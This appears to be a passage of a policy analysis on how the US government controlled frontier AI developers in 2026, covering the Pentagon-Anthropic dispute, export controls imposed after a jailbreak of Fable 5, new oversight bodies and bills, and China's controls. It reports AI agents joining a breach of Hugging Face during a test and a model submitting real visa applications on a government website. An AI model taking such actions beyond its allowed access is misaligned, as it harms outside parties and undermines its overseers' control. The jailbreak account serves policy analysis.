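The Pentagon's best argument is accountability. Voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and courts can punish officers who break them, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions, the rules for a military operation would depend on which company's software a unit used, and a new chief executive could change those rules. Michael also says that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibition. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but a commander would reasonably dislike even that arrangement.

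Anthropic's argument about weapons was that it had tested Claude and did not believe the model could reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake kills people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, government agencies can buy Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Analysts don't have time to track millions of people through such data, but a model could do it at little cost, and much of that tracking might be lawful.

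A promise to use a model only lawfully also leaves room for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive on these weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and senior officials' review of certain systems, but it does not ban them. The department can rewrite the directive on its own, and so change part of what it has promised.

The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But it does not justify requiring a company that sells trucks to the army to stop using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's announcement would have. The 2018 law covers only what contractors and subcontractors supply to the department, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not restore that wider boycott.

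The two sides now disagree even about what Anthropic's terms forbid. Michael said on television that they rule out battlefield management and weapons development in general, but the terms described in Lin's ruling are much narrower.

### What other developers agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Because Hegseth had made the "any lawful use" language mandatory in January, these companies presumably accepted some form of it.

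OpenAI says it accepted the language and kept limits of its own. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI stated in July that its contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Two of those limits look almost the same as Anthropic's. But the wording OpenAI published when it made its classified deal was less strict. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and ruled out independent direction of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, that limit would relax too. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor on the day it won the business his company had lost, but he was right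 that a limit tied to the customer's policy gives the supplier little control.

The episode shows how much a buyer's leverage depends on competition among suppliers. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other suppliers were willing to replace it. Replacing Claude still took a long time. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the move was nearly complete, more than six months after Trump's order.

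### The Defense Production Act

Congress has to renew most of the act's powers periodically. Three of them could matter to AI developers.

The first is the power to place priority orders, which a company must normally accept and fill before other orders. By common estimates, the Pentagon places about 300,000 of them a year, mostly for parts and materials that get little attention outside the defence industry.

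Allocation goes further by letting the government decide who gets a scarce good. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep medical masks and gloves from leaving the country. The president can control the general market for a material in this way only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market.

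The act also lets officials gather information by requiring reports, inspecting records and issuing subpoenas. A person who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

The reporting requirement in Biden's October 2023 order relied on the information power. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its safety tests, who held the model's weights, and how it protected them. The White House said in January 2024 that the department had begun requiring reports, and in September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make them quarterly. The rule had not taken effect when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

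The threshold was already high enough to exclude important models. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, OpenAI trained GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, with about two-thirds of the threshold amount of compute and would not have had to report it.

No court ruled on whether the reporting requirement was legal. Critics argued that the act lets officials gather information only to carry out the act, for example to place priority orders, and that Biden was using it to supervise AI safety. Supporters could answer that the Commerce Department has long used the same power to survey industries the armed forces depend on. The statute has not changed on this point, so a later president could try to reimpose the requirement with a new order.

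### Whether the act could compel a model

The government could most easily demand that a developer supply a model it already sells, but without the usage restrictions, as Hegseth threatened to do. Government lawyers would first cite the statute's text, which lets the president require any capable company to accept and perform an order. Anthropic was plainly capable of supplying Claude Gov, and deleting two clauses from a contract takes no engineering. Courts have also read the priority power broadly. In 1976 a federal appeals court excused McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late because officials had informally pressed it to put military orders first.

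Anthropic's lawyers could answer that the act determines whose order comes first but does not let the customer write the terms. Commerce Department regulations allow a supplier to reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale", and Anthropic could argue that its ban on autonomous weapons is one of those terms. But the government has a serious case on this demand. It would say that the phrase concerns matters such as price and payment. It could add that Anthropic had no single established set of terms, because it already gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave the public.

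An order to retrain a model would be harder to defend. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it would have to train a replacement to change what the model refuses to do, and the regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could cite Agent Orange, a herbicide that chemical companies made for it under the act in the 1960s, using a formula set by the military. It could also cite General Motors, which had never made ventilators before 2020, though the company was already preparing to make them when Trump issued his order.

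A developer would also make a free-speech argument. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a social-media platform's choices about which posts to show as expression, and a developer might say the same of its choices about what a model will answer. The government would reply that it wants a tool for its own use and is not telling the company what to say to the public. It is unclear which side would win. The government would also face a more practical problem, because the act exempts employment contracts and researchers who object could resign.

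The government has its weakest legal case when it tries to make a developer surrender the weights permanently. A separate part of the original act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. Officials could argue that the allocation power covers weights, since the act's definition of materials includes some technical information. But courts would ask why Congress had once needed a separate power to take property, and the steel seizure case would weigh against a president who acted without that power.

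The Pentagon may have little need for such an order for the models it already uses, because it or its contractors have working copies and no developer can switch off a model on a classified system. It would need the act to get the next model, but the regulations contain another obstacle. A supplier may reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. On its face, this exception protects the most advanced models that developers use only internally, which are the ones a government in a race with China would want most.

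Allocating compute would be legally simpler, because chips and data centres look much more like the goods Congress had in mind than a trained model does. A developer that kept its weights but lost its place in the queue for chips might become more willing to negotiate.

### Military and intelligence use

The best evidence that intelligence agencies use frontier models comes from Lin's ruling, according to which the government did not dispute that the agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses.

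Accounts of particular missions are less certain. CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. That timing would fit the phase-out period. Michael said in November that the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities". The public also does not know what the NSA found in its reported use of Mythos on Chinese networks, or whether anyone used the results in an attack.

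Defensive work is better documented, though mostly by the companies involved. Some of the organizations in Anthropic's trial programme reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk. Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. The defence contractor Booz Allen says one of its analysts used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

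None of this shows that a model has decided to kill someone or been used to spy on Americans in bulk. If either had happened on a classified system, even the developer might not know.

### Which powers the government has used

| Power | Use against a frontier developer | In court, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring "any lawful use" in contracts | Used since January 2026 | Not directly tested; Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers |
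| Excluding a supplier under the 2018 law | Used against Anthropic | Upheld 2–1; rehearing requested |
| Excluding a supplier under the 2010 law | Used against Anthropic | Ruled unlawful |
| Barring contractors from all dealings with a developer | Announced against Anthropic | Ruled unlawful |
| Defense Production Act: reports | Used under Biden, then dropped | Untested |
| Defense Production Act: priority order for a model | Threatened against Anthropic | Untested |
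| Defense Production Act: allocation of compute | Neither used nor openly threatened | Untested for AI |

The powers the government has used against an unwilling developer take business away from it but do not produce a model. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions and still went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The same sanction could work better on a smaller developer that sells mainly to defence contractors, or on a large one that had seen what happened to Anthropic and wanted to avoid it.

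Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it at a time when he had other suppliers. He would have had a stronger reason to invoke the Defense Production Act if only one company had a model the military thought it needed against China. Lin noted that Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. A future defence secretary who wanted to compel a developer would do better to describe it consistently as essential.

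## Who decides whether a new model may be released

When the Pentagon refuses to buy a company's models, everyone else can still use them. In the United States, the developer decides when to release a model to the public, and no federal law requires it to get permission first. The Trump administration confirmed this in an executive order on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, the administration sent Anthropic a letter that took the company's two most capable models off the market worldwide.

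### The order of 2 June

President Trump had nearly signed an earlier version of the order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited AI executives when it postponed the signing. According to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR describes the June version as scaled back, while Lennett describes the two versions as nearly identical.

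*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the central role to the NSA, whose director uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners. Trump gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

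The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public gets it. Anthropic, for instance, had given Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. The threshold also depends only on cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the process.

The order does not let officials delay a release if they dislike what they find, and a developer that declines to take part faces no penalty. Trump also included a clause saying that this part of the order does not authorize any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. The clause does not affect officials' powers under other laws, one of which lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports.

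### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Only a small number of partners in Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme received Mythos 5.

Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring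 it to have a licence to let any foreign national use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, except those with permanent residence.

The letter left American customers free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that night. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

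Sacks, who had left the White House by then, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes it. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to him, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described export controls as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

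Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It called the flaws found with the jailbreak minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without one. Before the launch, the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a *universal* jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

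Anthropic later tested its claim about other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order kept foreigners from getting something they could also have got from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a determined attacker might have got more out of the same weakness. Anthropic did not respond, in either statement, to the claim that it had refused to act before the letter came.

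Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its compute, so it had little to gain from a false alarm. Rasser objects that the government took one company's word over another's, with no trusted procedure for checking who was right.

Some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. But the episode ended within weeks, which suggests the government was not trying to ruin the company. Anthropic had also said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe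 it.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let a list of American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his letter, in which he wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

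By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Alongside it, Anthropic made four commitments:

- Officials would get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers.
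- Anthropic would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It would provide staff and compute for joint security research.
- It would help write a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic says the commitments build on nearly two years of cooperation. Neither side has published a formal agreement.

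The most important commitment is early access, which the 2 June order had left voluntary. Anthropic agreed to it while the department that had shut down its best product was deciding whether to allow the product back. Other developers now know that the government can shut down a release it is dissatisfied with, which gives them a stronger reason to offer early access than the order does.

Early access did not prevent this dispute, however. Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the administration still acted against the model three days after its release. Officials learn from a pre-release test only what the testers find, so they still need a rule for what to do when someone else finds more.

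Anthropic has proposed part of such a rule. It would work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that only reproduces what weaker models can do would score low on added capability. An industry standard might reduce disagreement about the facts, but officials may reasonably not want the companies to decide how much danger is acceptable.

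### Whether using a model counts as an export

Under the *deemed export* rule in US export law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. For example, showing a controlled chip design to a visiting Iranian engineer in Texas counts as exporting the design to Iran.

Commerce can also impose a licence requirement without writing a general rule, by sending a company an "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick's letter followed this form. He cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the requirement to every foreign national. He also cited a statute that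 allows interim controls on emerging technology.

The theory works best for an Anthropic employee who handles the model's weights. Ordinary users of a *hosted* model, one that runs on the company's own machines, receive only its answers. The Harvard essay gives several reasons to doubt that this "releases" the model:

- Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
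- The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.
- The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although experts can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

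Commerce could reply that giving users access to a model's answers can amount to releasing the model, since rivals can train their own models on those answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. The Harvard essay responds by analogy to the rule on object code, under which the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release. It argues that access to a model should likewise not count as a release just because the model could be copied.

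Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled "technology", because they contain information someone needs to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The user receives the answer, so it has clearly been released. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their help with harmless tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which is the factual point the two sides dispute.

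Some export lawyers are more sympathetic. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case that export controls have always reached intangible technology, and that it is prudent to stop a possible transfer first and examine the technical merits later. This is a good reason to act quickly in an emergency, but it does not establish that the law covers the activity. A broad reading would also give Commerce a say over nearly every foreign customer of an American AI company.

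No court has settled the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Anthropic's models, sued the government in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the directive and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's lawyers, says the company dropped the suit after access returned. No ruling therefore prevents Commerce from sending another developer a similar letter. Developers and their customers were worried about Commerce's willingness to intervene, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports.

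Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rasser would have Congress create a new agency to make these decisions, with emergency powers designed for AI. Critics would expect companies or politicians to capture such an agency. Rasser answers that in June a private company's unverified claim had already determined what the public could use. That is a fair reply about companies but a weaker one about politicians, since a president who appoints the agency's head could influence it much as he influences Commerce.

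### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the test had joined the July breach of Hugging Face.

The main federal response to that summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.) Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called these promises "morally binding" (MeriTalk, 2026), but nobody can enforce them in court, and the companies still decide when to release their models.

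Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

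The Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. If that period began with Trump's announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force's charter leaves industry with the main responsibility for managing risk, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in the Hindustan Times article *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force is to review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and suggest stronger responses under agencies' existing powers. Trump can extend its work or hand its functions to an agency.

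Its first test was an accident at Anthropic. The company disclosed in October that a model it was testing had been unable to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and submitted it. This happened 20 times between May and August, and each submission was an incomplete visa application. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

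The Force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Stan quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, it adopted its charter and assigned Michael to design a reporting process. It also asked the president's science advisers to study cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) in the conservative outlet RedState. The next day, the NSA and two civilian agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The Force's latest known output dates from October.

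Clayton wants Americans to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. For now, the Force has announced a duty but no penalty for breaching it. The choice of Michael could also discourage companies from being frank. He was the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic and had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Anthropic may now have to send its reports through a process he designed. American pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, partly so that they don't have to fear the recipient.

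### Three bills that would give officials a veto

Three House bills, each with a Democratic and a Republican sponsor, would turn parts of this improvised system into law. The table compares them, using MeriTalk for the American AI Security Act, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) for the AI Kill Switch Act, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act.

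| Bill | Trigger | Agency | Power | Time limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or release after major changes | NSA, under Commerce rules | Test the model and recommend changes, which the developer must generally make before release | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic incident outside testing | Homeland Security | Order a slowdown or shutdown | 15 days to report an incident | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
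| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | None reported | None reported |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. It would make the voluntary review of 2 June mandatory and extend it to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. But if the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. An aircraft maker has no such right when the Federal Aviation Administration is slow. The provision protects companies from endless delay, but it also means that a model could be released before its review is finished if the NSA has too few testers.

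Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. As written, the bill might not have applied to that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill covers systems a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing.

The bill also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so whether the bill covers it would depend on whether regulators count each model separately or treat a whole product line, such as Claude, as one system.

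Only the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, clearly covers frontier models that companies use internally. It would let the commerce secretary stop a company from developing a model or using it internally after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also require incident reports, independent audits and ongoing safety assessments. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems and have a committee take up the bill in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

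The main dispute is over state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding obligations in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections, but she had not published bill text for that change by 26 November. Lieu says he would reject any bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

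None of the three bills had become law by the beginning of December 2026. According to the latest reports, from the second half of November, the Kill Switch Act was before the Homeland Security Committee and the American AI Security Act was before two other committees. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 expires and must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Lieu hopes to pass his bill before then. If he fails, he will return as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls, though Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

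Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a more drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until the government had created an agency to protect the public.

### How much rivalry explains

If competition with China were driving state control, we would expect officials to cite it when they restrain American companies. The next table lists the main federal measures of 2025 and 2026, with the reasons given by the officials who wrote or defended them. In the table, "domestic politics" includes the economy and public opinion.

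| Date | Measure | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 2025 | Trump replaces Biden's AI policy | "Global AI dominance" | Rival state |
| May 2025 | Commerce drops Biden's rule on exports of chips and weights | The rule "stifled American innovation" | Domestic politics |
| June–July 2025 | Pentagon contracts with four developers | Military advantage over adversaries | Rival state |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Winning the race | Rival state |
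| Aug. 2025 | Government stake in Intel | Chip factories at home; a return for taxpayers | Rival state, domestic politics |
| Dec. 2025 | Permission to sell H200 chips to China | American jobs; keeping China dependent on American chips | Domestic politics, rival state |
| Dec. 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Fifty sets of rules would burden companies in a race with adversaries | Rival state, domestic politics |
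| Feb.–Mar. 2026 | Federal ban on Anthropic and supply-chain-risk designation | The military cannot trust or depend on this supplier | Control of a supplier |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on voluntary review | Cyber threats, theft by adversaries, AI dominance | Misuse, rival state |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A jailbreak; foreign military intelligence | Misuse, rival state |
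| 26–30 June 2026 | End of those controls | Adequate safeguards; "alignment" with American interests | Misuse |
| Sept. 2026 | White House Accord | Companies' "responsibilities to the American People" | Domestic politics |
| Oct. 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Keeping the American lead; handling breaches and failures | Rival state, accident |
| Oct. 2026 | Demand for incident reports | Anthropic's visa applications | Accident |
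| Oct.–Nov. 2026 | Justice Department task force | American leadership; misuse by foreign states and criminals | Rival state, misuse |
| 2026 | Order to call AI "super intelligence" | Accuracy; the technology's poor public image | Domestic politics |

Rivalry appears in ten of the sixteen rows, most often where the government was helping companies. Six of the measures freed companies from rules or brought them business: the two repeals, the Pentagon contracts, the Action Plan, the chip sales and the order against state laws. Officials or their defenders cited a rival state for five of them. Of the three measures that ordered developers to do something or shut them out of a market, only the June export order has a rival state in its row, which also lists misuse.

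Several entries mix motives, so exact counting would be unwise. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists cybersecurity, infrastructure protection and global leadership as reasons for the June order, without ranking them. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force meant to pursue both hostile states and ordinary fraudsters. Trump said publicly that his securities regulator likes "ACCURACY in language", while The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) links the renaming of AI to its unpopularity with voters.

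Stated reasons can also be false, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which would be odd if it suspected the company of sabotage. The table may therefore overstate the role of foreign threats. It could understate that role in the export case, where Lutnick gave Anthropic no details and may have had secret intelligence.

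The timing of events is harder to fake. Lutnick's letter came about a day after Amazon's warning about Fable 5, and the demand for incident reports came within days of Anthropic's disclosure. But when Moonshot narrowed the American lead by releasing Kimi K3 in July, officials announced no new controls on American developers in response. Chinese models were an easier target for restrictions. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act, for instance, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices.

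The June order shut out British users along with Chinese ones, which suggests that officials were mainly trying to contain a faulty safeguard quickly. Rivalry could still have made them more afraid of the jailbreak, since a hostile intelligence service would make better use of a hacking tool than most criminals could. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, told his followers he had "no words" for a government that wanted to sell China advanced chips while denying its allies the best models. Officials could answer that a ban on selected countries is easy to evade when a company cannot check nationality.

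Competition with China helps explain why the general rules are so weak. Trump began the order that ruled out licensing by refusing to "stifle" innovation. Asked about his new job, Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). His Force leaves most of the responsibility for risk with the companies. On this record, a developer has more reason to expect a government order after a jailbreak or accident of its own than after a Chinese breakthrough.

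## How China directs its AI companies, and how each side reads the other

A Chinese developer needs government approval before it offers a chatbot to the public in China, while an American developer can release a model without government approval. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to register with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and pass the security assessment that delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

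Much of the assessment concerns what the model will say. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a developer needed at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list, and no more than 5 percent of those on a list it was supposed to answer. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot, so frontier developers do go through this process. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so they can hold back the most advanced public models in China without directly restricting those that companies develop internally.

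On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries also proposed export controls. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Its thresholds for large models are more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in a model's weights), or capability in the world's top ten. Biden's 2023 order used the same compute threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking took about one twenty-fourth of that compute to train. The parameter threshold would affect newer models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, according to the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The two accounts differ on whether the draft would also restrict smaller models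 trained on "important data", roughly data whose leak could harm national security or social stability.

Under the draft export controls, foreign customers could still send requests to a restricted model on its developer's machines, and the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source work, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Companies must register before they export a listed technology. Within a week of the announcement, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could publish and license their models overseas. Neither company immediately confirmed this. If the post is right, Beijing can now stop a Chinese developer from publishing its weights, but has so far let two developers go ahead.

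### Party committees and shareholdings

Chinese company law requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organizations, and the party's own rules call for a branch wherever at least three members work. Alibaba has had a party organization for well over a decade. In April 2018, after regulators shut down ByteDance's joke-sharing app, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly. He promised to strengthen party work in the company and hire thousands more content reviewers. But that case concerned media content, and there is no comparable public account of a party committee deciding how DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot trains or releases a model.

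*Special management shares*, also called golden shares, have a clearer record. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups taking such stakes to demand at least 1 percent of the company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In 2017 the internet regulator ordered online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares*. A fund linked to the regulator took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese unit and the right to name one of its three directors. The fund chose Wu Shugang, who gained a say in strategy, acquisitions and the division of profits, according to AsiaFundManagers. In Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the legal scholar Angela Zhang says such stakes have let the government veto important decisions.

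In January 2023 a similar fund bought 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary, which appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. The purchase was meant to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. It gave the state no known role in Alibaba's Qwen models. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot is publicly known to have a special management share.

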